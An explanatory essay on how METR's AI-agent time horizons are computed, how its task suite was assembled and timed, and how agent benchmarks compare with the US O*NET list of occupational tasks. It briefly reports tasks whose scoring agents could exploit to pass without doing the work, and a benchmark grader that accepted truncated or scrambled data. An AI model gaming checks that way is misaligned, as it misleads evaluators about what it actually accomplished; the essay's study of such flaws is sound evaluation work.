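# How well AI agent benchmark tasks represent real occupational work

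## Time horizons and the body of work they describe

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and reading the result of each before choosing the next. Evaluators measure agents with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the agent solved. Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare because one set of tasks may be far harder than another. A benchmark also stops being informative once agents solve nearly all of its tasks.

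In 2025, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests how capable and how dangerous AI systems are, proposed a person's working time as a common unit. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people on 170 tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and worked out each agent's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeded about half the time. On these tasks, the time horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

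Expressing the result in hours makes it easy to understand, but readers can mistake "a two-hour horizon" for a claim about two hours of anyone's work. The estimate comes from a couple of hundred tasks, nearly all in computing, and applies to other work only to the extent that that work resembles those tasks.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR scores agents on a fixed set of tasks called its task suite. The shortest tasks in the 2025 suite take a person seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, after inferring the conversion rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times as fast. Code scores every attempt, without human judgment.

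METR measures a task's length by paying people to do it. These baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and they earn bonuses for succeeding and for being fast. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one baseliner succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half.

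METR leaves failed human attempts out of the calculation. METR researcher David Rein defended this choice to the podcast host Filan in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, arguing that a failure is much less informative about the task than a success, because people give up out of boredom or have never used a tool the task depends on. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that taking the failures into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. For some tasks METR has no usable human time, so its staff estimate one. When METR (2026) released an enlarged suite of 228 tasks in January as Time Horizon 1.1, it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more.

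Each agent then attempts every task several times, and METR records each attempt as a success or a failure. From these records it fits a curve for each agent:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted probability of success and t is the task's length. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Each agent has its own fitted values of h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is σ(0), or one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

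For an agent with h = 60 minutes and β = 0.86, a 12-minute task gives log 60 − log 12 = 1.61, using natural logarithms. Multiplying by 0.86 gives 1.38, and σ(1.38) is about 0.80. A five-hour task is as far above the horizon on a log scale as the 12-minute task is below it, so the same calculation gives about 0.20.

| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
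| 30 minutes | 64% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 36% |
| 5 hours | 20% |
| 16 hours | 8% |

The value 0.86 is illustrative but realistic. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon, and a factor of five corresponds to β ≈ 0.86. Because the slope is gentle, an agent with a one-hour horizon fails one in five tasks that take a person 12 minutes, yet completes some that take a person a full working day.

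The formula assumes that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by the same proportion. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a flexible curve. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

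A time horizon also depends on the mix of tasks used to measure it. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon therefore mostly reflects which tasks are in the suite. Replacing some of the tasks GPT-5 always solves with equally long ones it never solves would lower its horizon, even though the model hadn't changed.

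### Population, frame and sample

In survey statistics, the target population is everything a result is meant to describe. The sampling frame is the list or source researchers draw from, and the sample is what they draw. If a pollster surveys a city's residents by calling a thousand numbers from a landline directory, the residents are the target population, the directory is the sampling frame, and the thousand numbers are the sample. Calling more numbers from the directory reduces the error from an unlucky draw, but not the error from leaving out residents without landlines.

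The sample behind a time horizon is the task suite, but the sampling frame is harder to identify. METR took most of the tasks from two of its earlier benchmarks and wrote the shortest ones specially, without drawing at random from any list of software work. In a January note on the measure's limitations (METR, 2026), one of the 2025 paper's main authors conceded that the distribution behind the suite is "not super well-defined".

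The fitted h therefore depends on the sample of tasks as well as the agent, and METR's revision of the suite shows how much the sample matters. Time Horizon 1.1 added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although neither model had changed. METR attributes the shifts mainly to the changed tasks and to random variation between runs, with a small share due to new testing software. It also thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating the pool without rigid selection criteria.

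Kwa and colleagues had already seen something similar when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks and 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's o1 had the longer horizon on SWE-bench Verified, at 51 minutes compared with 39 on METR's tasks. This comparison is less clean, and some of the disagreement comes from how the task times were obtained. The SWE-bench times are annotators' guesses for an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code. When METR's baseliners tried four tasks that the annotators had placed under 15 minutes, they needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

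METR publishes error bars, which it calculates by repeatedly redrawing tasks and runs at random from its own results and refitting the curve each time. For Claude Opus 4.5, Time Horizon 1.1 gives 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. The interval reflects chance variation in which tasks and runs are drawn, but it contains no information about kinds of work that the suite leaves out. A larger suite of the same kind would narrow the interval without filling that gap.

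### Three bodies of work a reader might have in mind

The narrowest candidate for the target population is well-defined, low-context software tasks. Context is the relevant knowledge that an experienced employee has but the task's instructions leave out, so a competent freelancer could take on a low-context task from a written brief. A much broader candidate is everything a software engineer does, including changing a codebase they have known for years, deciding what to build, and agreeing on it with colleagues. The broadest is all occupational work, where software engineering is one of hundreds of jobs.

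METR's researchers make a claim only about the narrowest of these. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, has called the suite fairly representative of software tasks that are well defined and measurable, need little context, and can be done without a graphical interface. He added that the team had not tried to build a perfectly stratified sample. His larger worry was whether tasks of this kind resemble real work at all. Kwa helped build the suite and his judgement seems reasonable, but it isn't a measurement.

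Kwa's guess, which he labels speculative, is that horizons on most other software tasks probably lie within a factor of about ten of those on the suite. For an agent with a one-hour horizon on the suite, that range runs from six minutes to ten hours. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do eight hours of an experienced professional's daily work, and suggests a new hire or an outside contractor as the better comparison. Yet the forecast that made the 2025 paper famous concerns software work in general. Kwa and colleagues predicted that, if their results generalise to real-world software tasks, AI systems would be able within five years to automate many software tasks that take people a month. The forecast depends on that condition because the measurements cover a narrower set of tasks.

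METR does not claim that its time horizons apply to all occupational work, and its paper gives reasons to think the tasks differ systematically from economically valuable work. None requires a mouse or involves cooperating or competing with anyone. Few penalize a single mistake, and few demand very high reliability. METR considers the heavy weighting towards software engineering and machine-learning research the most important difference. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and has some evidence for this. According to METR's January note, a follow-up study found horizons in mathematics fairly similar to those in software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require operating a computer by sight. At that ratio, an agent with a two-hour horizon on the suite would have a horizon of one to three minutes on those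 tasks.

The tilt towards software and AI research is partly deliberate. Rein gave Filan three reasons: these fields matter most to the dangers METR studies, above all AI that speeds up its own development; code can check the answers; and AI developers concentrate their own efforts there. The suite was not designed to survey the labour market, so being unrepresentative of it does not mean the suite failed at its purpose. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), keeps the focus on AI research. It also adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the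 designs useful. AI research therefore includes both well-defined work and work that is not, and a suite limited to the first kind could miss much of what even an AI researcher does.

### Level and growth

To interpret a time horizon as a measure of work, readers need to know how much the sampled tasks differ from the work in question, and whether that difference changes the horizon's level, its growth rate, or both. Changes in level and growth rate have very different consequences, as Kwa and colleagues illustrate with o1, whose horizon was 39 minutes. Reaching one working month (167 hours) takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at the 218 days per doubling they assume. Halving o1's starting horizon delays that date by 0.6 years, while making each doubling take twice as long delays it by 4.8 years.

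By the same arithmetic, if horizons on real engineering work were always a tenth of those on the suite, real work would trail by 3.3 doublings, or about two years. Kwa guesses that the factor is a constant ten. If horizons on real work also double more slowly, the gap widens every year, so no fixed factor can correct for it. Distinguishing these cases requires comparisons at more than one date.

METR trusts the growth rate more than any single horizon. It argues that a sample of unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon and so barely changes the slope of the trend, as long as the bias affects old and new models alike. That condition did not quite hold in the move to Time Horizon 1.1, where horizons mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. The new figure is still within the old one's margin of error.

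ErnestScribbler's analysis partly supports METR's view. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical spread between people, changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the variations altered the human times and kept METR's tasks, so they cannot show how a different mix of work would affect the trend. In the November 2026 essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentator argues that horizons on real work are shorter and grow more slowly, but the evidence on growth is OpenAI's internal data only from June to October.

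## How tasks get into a time-horizon suite

The mix of tasks that ErnestScribbler's analysis held fixed resulted from practical decisions by METR's staff about where to look for tasks, what to pay for them, which to discard, and how to time the rest. Most of these decisions had sensible reasons, but nearly all of them also excluded some kind of work.

### Who wrote the tasks

The 170 tasks in Kwa and colleagues' 2025 paper came from three collections. Ninety-seven came from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), METR's collection of problems in cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research engineering problems that METR's staff wrote. The other 66 were SWAA tasks (Software Atomic Actions), single-step questions that METR created for the paper.

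METR needed the SWAA questions because its existing tasks were too hard for old models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 fail all of those tasks, which leaves no curve to fit. A SWAA question might ask which of four files probably contains a password, which team should look into an alert, or what single word completes a line of code. METR produced 71 questions without trying them on any model, then dropped five that more than one baseliner failed. Claude wrote many of the questions, according to Kwa's reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025), by abstractapplic, a pseudonymous writer who had contributed one task.

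HCAST's tasks have more varied origins. METR paid outside contributors to write some, and others were already public problems. The 97 tasks fall into 46 families of similar tasks, such as making crossword puzzles of different sizes. To keep large families from dominating, METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of nine therefore counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

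Reusing public problems saves labour, but the answers may be in a model's training data. In a tally of 91 tasks that Kwa posted, 35 had public solutions, 22 had public problems but no public solutions, and 32 were fully private. The critic Nathan Witkin checked 35 of the 46 task families for *Against the METR graph* and similarly found that 21 used public problems, 11 of which had public solutions. He argues that memorised answers would raise scores on some tasks but not others, making the results hard to interpret.

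Memorisation may affect the trend, but it is hard to tell by how much. When abstractapplic refitted the trend using only fully private HCAST tasks, the projected date for month-long tasks slipped to 2039. Megan Kinniment of METR suspected that his filter had mostly removed the easiest tasks, because it also excluded SWAA, whose questions METR has never published. With SWAA restored, the date was only about half a year later than with the full suite. Kwa added that there are too few private tasks to test the trend, because using them alone would make its error bars about seven times wider. The private subset doesn't show a large effect, but it is too small to rule one out.

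All 73 tasks that METR added in the January 2026 revision came from HCAST, which already supplied 57% of the suite. They were not in the original paper because they had not yet passed METR's quality checks. HCAST's share rose to between 68% and 75%, depending on which 15 tasks METR removed. METR mostly removed or edited tasks because of confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or scoring that agents could exploit to pass without doing the work. Those are good reasons to fix a test, but they have little to do with whether the suite has the right mix of work.

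### What METR asked contributors for

METR's public call for tasks is the fullest account of what it was looking for, though METR marked it as out of date in March 2024 and replaced it with a development guide. The call offered contributors a one-in-ten chance of $200 for a useful idea, $200 for a detailed specification, and much more for a finished and tested task. The base price of a finished task was three times the estimated cost of hiring a person to do it. For a task that would take an engineer earning $100 an hour ten hours, METR would pay the task's author $3,000, or perhaps $4,500 with a bonus for covering an important ability that the collection lacked.

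The call had three main requirements. A task should take a human professional more than two hours, and preferably at least six according to the detailed guidance. It should be easy to check for bugs and loopholes, so that METR could trust a success or a failure. It should also suit the strengths of language-model agents, so that an agent could complete it by writing code, using the command line or doing other text-based work.

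One of METR's example tasks was to build a web page for playing an obscure variant of a well-known board game. METR liked this idea because the rules already existed and people had tested them for ambiguity, the setup was simple, and models were unlikely to have memorised a solution. It also saw three drawbacks. Someone might later post a solution online. Checking the game would mean exploring many unusual positions, so METR suggested requiring the program to load any given position, which makes testing faster. Parts of the task would also be unfair to an agent that cannot see the screen. One way to vary the difficulty was to drop the graphical interface and ask only for the game's logic. That would also solve the vision problem, but the task would then be a programming exercise with a testable answer instead of a commission for a playable game.

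METR gave as an example of a bad task idea a cybercrime scenario in which a simulated victim has to respond to what the agent does. It preferred tasks that needed no person to play a part or supervise the run. It also preferred stored copies of documentation and websites to the live internet, so that a task would stay equally hard over time. It wanted to avoid having too many tasks depend on the same skill, such as browsing or logging in to websites, because a small improvement in that skill would then cause a sudden jump in scores. These preferences make agents easier to compare over time, but they count against tasks like dealing with a customer or keeping a live service running.

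METR also wanted realistic tasks. It asked for tasks whose difficulty came from ordinary problems, such as a broken Python installation, untidy data or unhelpful search results, and it preferred work that people were actually doing over elaborate scenarios. But it recognised that realism could conflict with checkability. It noted that it might be hard to make a question about a set of documents difficult enough without making the scoring subjective. A contributor could simplify such a question until it had one right answer or drop it, and either way the suite would lose some of the harder judgement that research involves.

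The call still allowed people to score the results, and METR said it preferred a reliable human rubric to unreliable code. By the 2025 paper, code scored every task in the suite. METR has since partly reversed this. In its November 2026 update, according to Newsroom America, models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

### What a finished task looks like

A finished HCAST task consists of written instructions, some starting files and a scoring program. The instructions run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs. Kwa and colleagues say that each task isolates a specific unit of work that someone can reliably finish within a time limit, so it usually needs much less context than the average task in the middle of a larger project. All the tasks can be done by editing text through a command-line shell. A professional with a few years' experience in the field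 should be able to solve most of them.

A long task also has to be one connected piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because different people could do them in parallel. It describes the typical long task as debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. This is a reasonable way to measure difficulty, but it means a day spent processing two hundred similar invoices counts as a task of a couple of minutes, and a lot of paid work is similarly repetitive.

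Before submitting a task, the contributor had to get someone else to work through it using only the instructions. This tester noted progress about every half hour and recorded anything confusing. METR expected testing to take a substantial part of the total labour because a task can go wrong in many ways, such as a scoring bug, a missing file or an unintended shortcut. For the 2025 paper, METR confirmed that at least one person had completed each task. Many of those people were METR staff or worked under looser conditions than baseliners, so their attempts don't count towards the published human results.

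Requiring that at least one person has completed a task ensures that agents don't fail because the task is impossible. It also rules out work whose outcome nobody knows in advance, such as an experiment that may not produce anything or a fault that an engineer may never track down.

The process is expensive, which limits how selective METR can be. Rein told Filan that creating tasks takes more money and effort than any other part of the work. Kwa wrote that METR made about as few tasks as it could while keeping acceptable error bars, and that it had spent over $150,000 on baselining alone.

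### How a task gets its length

METR times the three collections in different ways. Its own employees answered the SWAA questions in a custom web application, which stopped the clock when they chose an answer. The RE-Bench tasks are all eight hours long by design. Human baseliners had about eight hours to get the best score they could, and an agent succeeds if it matches the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours. The baseliners could use AI tools, which Kwa and colleagues think may have raised the score an agent has to match.

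Most of the difficulty with HCAST tasks is in timing them properly. METR recruited baseliners, the people it times on the tasks, mainly through its staff's professional networks, according to Witkin, and matched them to tasks by hand. It recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. Baseliners made 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and 286 succeeded. Only the times of successful attempts count towards a task's length, so nearly half the attempts have no effect on it.

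Leaving out failures matters most for long tasks, where baseliners often succeed less than half the time. METR paid for up to eight hours per task. In an example from abstractapplic, one task takes people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours and another takes 1 to 100 hours, with all times in each range equally likely. With an eight-hour cutoff, the successful times for both tasks are spread evenly between 1 and 8 hours, with a geometric mean of about 4 hours. Without the cutoff, the geometric means would be about 5 hours and 39 hours. The cutoff results differ only in the success rates, 78% for the first task and 7% for the second, and METR leaves failures out of its calculation.

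Kwa and colleagues accept that this makes long tasks look shorter than they are. Like Rein, they think many human failures are weak evidence of a task's difficulty. They add that the pay encouraged baseliners to guess quickly or give up early so they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. The baseliners' time horizon, calculated in the same way as for AI models, was about an hour and a half, although they could work for up to eight hours. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low for the same reason.

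Witkin thinks pay distorted the times in the opposite direction. METR paid $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest. Because only one person per task could win the speed bonus, he argues, most baseliners would earn more by working slowly. This would be true of someone with no other tasks to do, but someone who could start another task would earn the same hourly rate there, with a new chance of a bonus, and would gain nothing by working slowly on the first. Some baseliners probably had an incentive to work slowly, but Witkin does not show that it was stronger than the incentive to work fast.

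METR would also have underestimated how long the hardest tasks take an average professional if it gave them to its strongest baseliners. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the public data and asked METR for more. He warns that this bias could change the doubling time, which held steady in all his other checks. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals around horizons by 14%.

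METR staff watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on HCAST tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Two ten-minute tasks can therefore involve very different amounts of actual work. This may be part of the reason Fithian found almost no increase in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes.

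METR says on its measurements page that its task lengths are probably too long, because baseliners know much less about the task than someone doing similar work as part of their job. Kwa and colleagues say that dropping failed baseline attempts probably makes the lengths too short. Both can be true, since a task can take a baseliner longer than METR recorded and still take someone in the job much less time. But the two errors don't necessarily cancel out, and the one from dropped failures grows with task length.

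When no baseliner completes a task, METR has to estimate how long it takes a human. For 21 HCAST tasks in the 2025 paper, it based the estimates on the times of testers who had not worked under strict baseline conditions and on the lengths of similar tasks that people had completed. Rein's example, from memory, is breaking a modified version of MD5, an old method for computing a short fingerprint of a file. The agent has to find two inputs with the same fingerprint, which requires knowing the published attacks and adapting one. These estimates can change considerably. In the January 2026 revision, METR updated the human times of 26 tasks.

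### One contributor's experience

abstractapplic's task is one of those with an estimated length. He wrote it in April 2024, and no baseliner ever completed it. METR therefore relied mainly on the number of hours his tester reported. He had to recruit and manage that tester himself, and METR paid both of them more if the reported time was longer. He says that he was completely honest and that he trusts his tester, but that he is uneasy about a system that gives contractors a reason to exaggerate.

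He also found that METR's published data lists the easy version of his task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. At least one of those numbers must be wrong. The error isn't necessarily due to exaggeration, since both versions came from the same people with the same incentive, but the quality checks didn't catch it.

Neither of the METR staff who replied disputed his account of the payments or explained the 18-hour figure. Kwa said he wished METR had baselines for every task, but expected it to move on to a different way of arguing for safety before getting them. Kinniment mostly discussed how much confidence to place in each result, and wrote that METR is least confident about how far any of them applies to real software work.

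abstractapplic then checked whether the estimated lengths affected the main result. He removed every task with an estimated length and refitted the trend, and the projections barely moved. He suggests two explanations. METR's staff may have been good at correcting inflated reports, or most of the estimated tasks may have been so hard that no model of the time could do them. A task that every model fails has little influence on the fitted curve, whether its recorded length is 10 hours or 18.

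The second explanation is less reassuring now than it was in 2025. He warned then that the estimates might matter more for stronger agents, and on its measurements page, METR now describes horizons above 16 hours as unreliable. Few of the longest tasks have measured human times, so the strongest agents' results depend heavily on estimates like the ones for his task. If those estimates are too long, the horizons of agents that complete the tasks will be too long as well.

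### Work that doesn't get in

Correcting the lengths would not help with work that never becomes a task. The table lists the main kinds of work missing from the suite behind Time Horizon 1.1 and why each is missing.

| Kind of work | Why it is missing |
|---|---|
| Cooperating, negotiating or competing with others | METR avoided tasks that need a simulated person, and no task involves another agent |
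| Using software with a mouse | A text-only shell has to be enough to complete the task |
| Responding to events as they happen | METR preferred fixed conditions, so the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it |
| Work that depends on knowing an organisation and its history | An outsider has to be able to succeed from the instructions and files |
| Work whose quality only a person can judge | Code has to score the result |

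## Benchmark tasks compared with the US list of occupational tasks

The importance of these omissions depends on how much paid work they involve. To estimate that, researchers need a list of what people do at work. For the United States, they usually use O*NET, the Department of Labor's public database of occupations.

### How O*NET describes a job

O*NET sorts about 55,000 job titles into roughly a thousand occupations and describes each occupation through short task statements, such as "prepare adjusting journal entries" for accountants. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) counts 18,796 statements across 923 occupations. O*NET also lists work activities, which are actions common to many jobs, such as getting information or working with computers. The 41 broadest activities are divided into intermediate and detailed ones. An accountant and a nurse share many activities but few task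 statements.

According to *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), workers first say whether a task is part of their job, and those who do it then rate how often on a seven-step scale that ends at "hourly or more". About 12,500 tasks have these ratings. O*NET also publishes scores for how important each task and activity is to the job.

O*NET does not record how long tasks take. This is the most serious gap for a comparison with time-horizon suites, because a horizon is a task length. The statement about journal entries, for example, could describe an accountant making one entry in five minutes or closing a company's books over two days. O*NET alone therefore cannot show how much of the economy consists of tasks shorter than two hours.

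The lists also lag behind changes in work, and Bouquet and Sheffi caution that they don't cover everything people do. AI research, the field METR cares about most, has no complete list of tasks, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The paper credits Favaro and Wright with making a start on one. They sorted Anthropic's model research into 378 categories weighted by staff time, but published only the totals.

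### Mapping 43 benchmarks onto the list

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) mapped 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks to O*NET's 1,016 occupations. They included a benchmark if agents have to act in an interactive environment, such as a web browser or a command line, and at least some of its tasks correspond to real work. The collection includes SWE-bench and benchmarks for online shopping, travel planning and simulated conversations, but not METR's suite.

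The researchers arranged O*NET into two trees. The domain tree starts with 23 job families, such as management or legal work, which split into occupations and then into task statements. The skill tree has four main branches (taking in information, mental processes, work output, and interacting with others) that lead down to the 41 work activities.

OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted the benchmark tasks. For each one, it received the task's instructions and a flattened list of the branches, and returned every branch the task belonged to. It placed 77.1% of the tasks in more than one job family. To save money, the researchers drew tasks from the larger benchmarks in batches of five until new batches reached almost no new branches. In total, GPT-5 sorted 10,288 tasks.

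GPT-5 returned a valid domain for 91.2% of the tasks and a valid skill for 95.5%. According to the paper's main text, two people checked 90 randomly chosen mappings, with agreement of 90.9% on domains and 89.3% on skills. An appendix gives a conflicting account, in which three graduate students checked 20 tasks from each benchmark, which would be several hundred in total, with agreement of 92% and 93%. Many of the disagreements concerned tasks like "build a music recommendation system", which could belong to media or to computing. Such tasks blur the line between software and other work, the distinction that matters most here.

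Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 56.5% of the domain tree and 85.4% of the skill tree. Skill coverage is higher because a single task usually draws on several general activities but belongs to only a few kinds of job. The computer and mathematical family, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment, has by far the largest concentration of tasks. Wang and colleagues contrast this family with three others where most of the work is digital but benchmark tasks are rare.

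| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

A language model had to label each O*NET task as either digital or physical, even a manager's conversation with an unhappy employee. If it labelled most such conversations digital, the 88% in the "digital" column overstates how much management work an agent at a computer could attempt.

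The percentages in the right-hand column depend on the sampling method. Three benchmarks, one each for programming problems, web shopping and routine business software, supply 68% of the 72,342 tasks. Sampling cut each of them to between 300 and 860 tasks, so large and small benchmarks count much more equally in the percentages than their sizes would suggest. The sampling rule is unlikely to explain a share as small as 0.3% for legal work, but a different rule would change the exact figures.

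At the level of skills, Wang and colleagues find that benchmarks concentrate on two activities, getting information and working with computers, which they put at 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. If the 41 activities divide up all employment, an even split would give each of them 2.4%, so neither activity is unusually rare in real jobs. The stronger finding is that benchmarks give very little attention to interacting with others, one of the four main branches, although it is part of most jobs.

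Wang and colleagues think the pattern arises because developers find it convenient to use work with clear written instructions and easily checked results. METR asked for much the same qualities in its call for tasks.

### Why coverage is not representativeness

Coverage is the share of branches with at least one benchmark task. Every domain figure Wang and colleagues report is a multiple of 1/23 (56.5% is 13/23), so the domain measure evidently counts job families. A benchmark with one legal task covers the legal family as fully as a benchmark with a thousand, and a single task can cover a family that employs millions of people. Terminal-Bench, whose tasks agents carry out through a command line, and OfficeBench, which was built for office work, each cover nine of the 23 families.

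Matching benchmarks to more detailed tasks doesn't show how much work they cover, because labour is spread very unevenly across tasks. Bouquet and Sheffi estimate that the top 10% of O*NET tasks account for 61% of labour in the jobs they analyse. A benchmark could therefore cover the other 90% of tasks but only 39% of that labour. Within an occupation, the top three tasks take up about 31% of labour on average.

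*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) counts one office occupation as represented by 117 test items in its benchmark, but those items cover only one of the ten work activities relevant to that job. A benchmark that spreads its tasks evenly across fields can also misrepresent the fields' relative sizes. *OccuBench* (2026) has 100 scenarios in 65 specialised fields, with no more than three from any field, so a small field can count for as much as a very large one.

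The map also relies on what a task's instructions ask for, while a score depends only on what the grader checks. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) examines a task from APEX-SWE, a software benchmark, that asks an agent to upload a file of user records. The instructions describe record-keeping, but the six tests check that a correctly formatted, non-empty file arrives and never compare it with the original. The researchers wrote one script that uploaded only the first row and another that scrambled every email address, and both passed. In 13 of the 25 public tasks of this type, an agent could alter data from the source and still pass.

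### Weighting by heads, wages or time

Whether a mix of tasks is representative depends on how much weight each kind of work gets. Wang and colleagues weight job families in two ways, by the number of people employed and by the wage bill, which is employment multiplied by salary. Management gets more weight by wage bill than by headcount, and personal care gets less. Headcount is suited to estimating how many people AI might affect, and the wage bill to estimating economic value.

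Neither weight measures how people divide their time within a job, so Bouquet and Sheffi estimated this from O*NET's frequency ratings. They converted each rating into a number of times per year, with "daily" becoming 260 and "hourly or more" becoming 2,080. Suppose 80% of the people in an occupation do task A, half of them daily and half 104 times a year. The average worker does it 0.8 × (0.5 × 260 + 0.5 × 104), or about 146 times a year. If everyone does task B 24 times a year and the job has no other tasks, A's estimated share of work time is 146 out of 170, or 86%.

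This calculation treats every task as equally long. A task's correct share of time is its yearly frequency times its duration, divided by the sum of that product over all tasks in the job. If B takes ten times as long as A, A's share drops from 86% to 38%. Bouquet and Sheffi think durations are unlikely to differ by more than a factor of ten.

They tested the assumption by letting all non-routine tasks take longer than routine ones. When non-routine tasks take twice as long, the original shares still account for 86% of the variation in the adjusted shares, and at five times as long they account for 56%. This is reasonably reassuring for broad comparisons between occupations. But the test gives every non-routine task the same multiplier, so it doesn't cover cases where one such task takes ten minutes and another takes three days. Time-horizon suites exist because tasks differ in this way,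 and the tasks in METR's suite range from seconds to many hours.

The choice of weight also changes estimates of what AI can affect. Bouquet and Sheffi applied their shares to a 2023 classification of tasks by whether a language model could halve the time they take without loss of quality.

| Type of task | Share of labour | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|
| A language model can't halve the time | 43% | 34% |
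| A chatbot alone could halve the time | 15% | 15% |
| Software built on a language model could halve the time | 42% | 51% |

O*NET's importance scores can't stand in for the time workers spend on tasks. When Bouquet and Sheffi used them as weights, people in more specialised jobs appeared to earn less, the opposite of the result with frequency weights. They take this as a sign that importance ratings capture how much a task stands out and only weakly reflect how much labour goes into it. Wang and colleagues base their employment figures for skills on importance scores, and warn that the figures show relative importance, not numbers of workers.

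Without a record of how long real tasks take, some researchers estimate it from the benchmarks themselves. *Efficiency vs Capability* uses the 96 METR tasks with timed human attempts to estimate how AI research hours are spread over tasks of different lengths. By this estimate, each doubling of an agent's time horizon lets it take over about 60% of the research work still left to people. Across the plausible range of estimates, the same formula gives a share anywhere from 30% to 73%. The method also assumes that METR's tasks have the same spread of lengths as real research, which is itself in dispute.

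### Where METR's suite falls on the map

METR's tasks would cluster in a small part of the domain tree, because O*NET puts software developers, data scientists and information security analysts in the computer and mathematical family. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* notes that, by some measures, people can do about 35% of tasks in the US economy remotely, and software tasks are only some of those.

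The coverage of METR's benchmark might resemble that of the benchmarks most similar to it. SWE-bench has tasks in three of the 23 job families and seven of the 41 activities. MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems, has tasks in eight families, presumably because its data come from many fields, although every task is to train a model. METR's machine-learning tasks might also be counted in several families for the same reason.

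None of METR's tasks involves another person, so one main branch of the skill tree would be nearly empty. Hua and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this leaves out. They sorted 12,464 O*NET statements, mostly from jobs that require substantial preparation, into 18 kinds of activity. Troubleshooting, which describes METR's typical long task, accounts for about 7% of the statements. Teaching, advising, coordinating, and representing a client or organisation together account for about 20%. These percentages are based on the number of statements rather than hours worked, so they reflect the variety of work better than the time spent on it.

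### How horizons differ between kinds of work

An unrepresentative mix of tasks would matter little if agents had similar time horizons in every domain. METR's follow-up study, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), tested whether they do, using nine existing benchmarks. METR ran almost no new experiments, relying instead on published scores and available information about how long the tasks take people. Where a benchmark had only one overall score, METR assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as it does on its own task suite, then calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

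OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer by sight, illustrates the method. Its tasks take people a median of about 112 seconds, and the best agent in spring 2025 scored 42.5%. Because that agent succeeded a little less than half the time on tasks of about two minutes, its horizon must have been between one and two minutes. The best horizons on METR's suite at that time were about 100 minutes.

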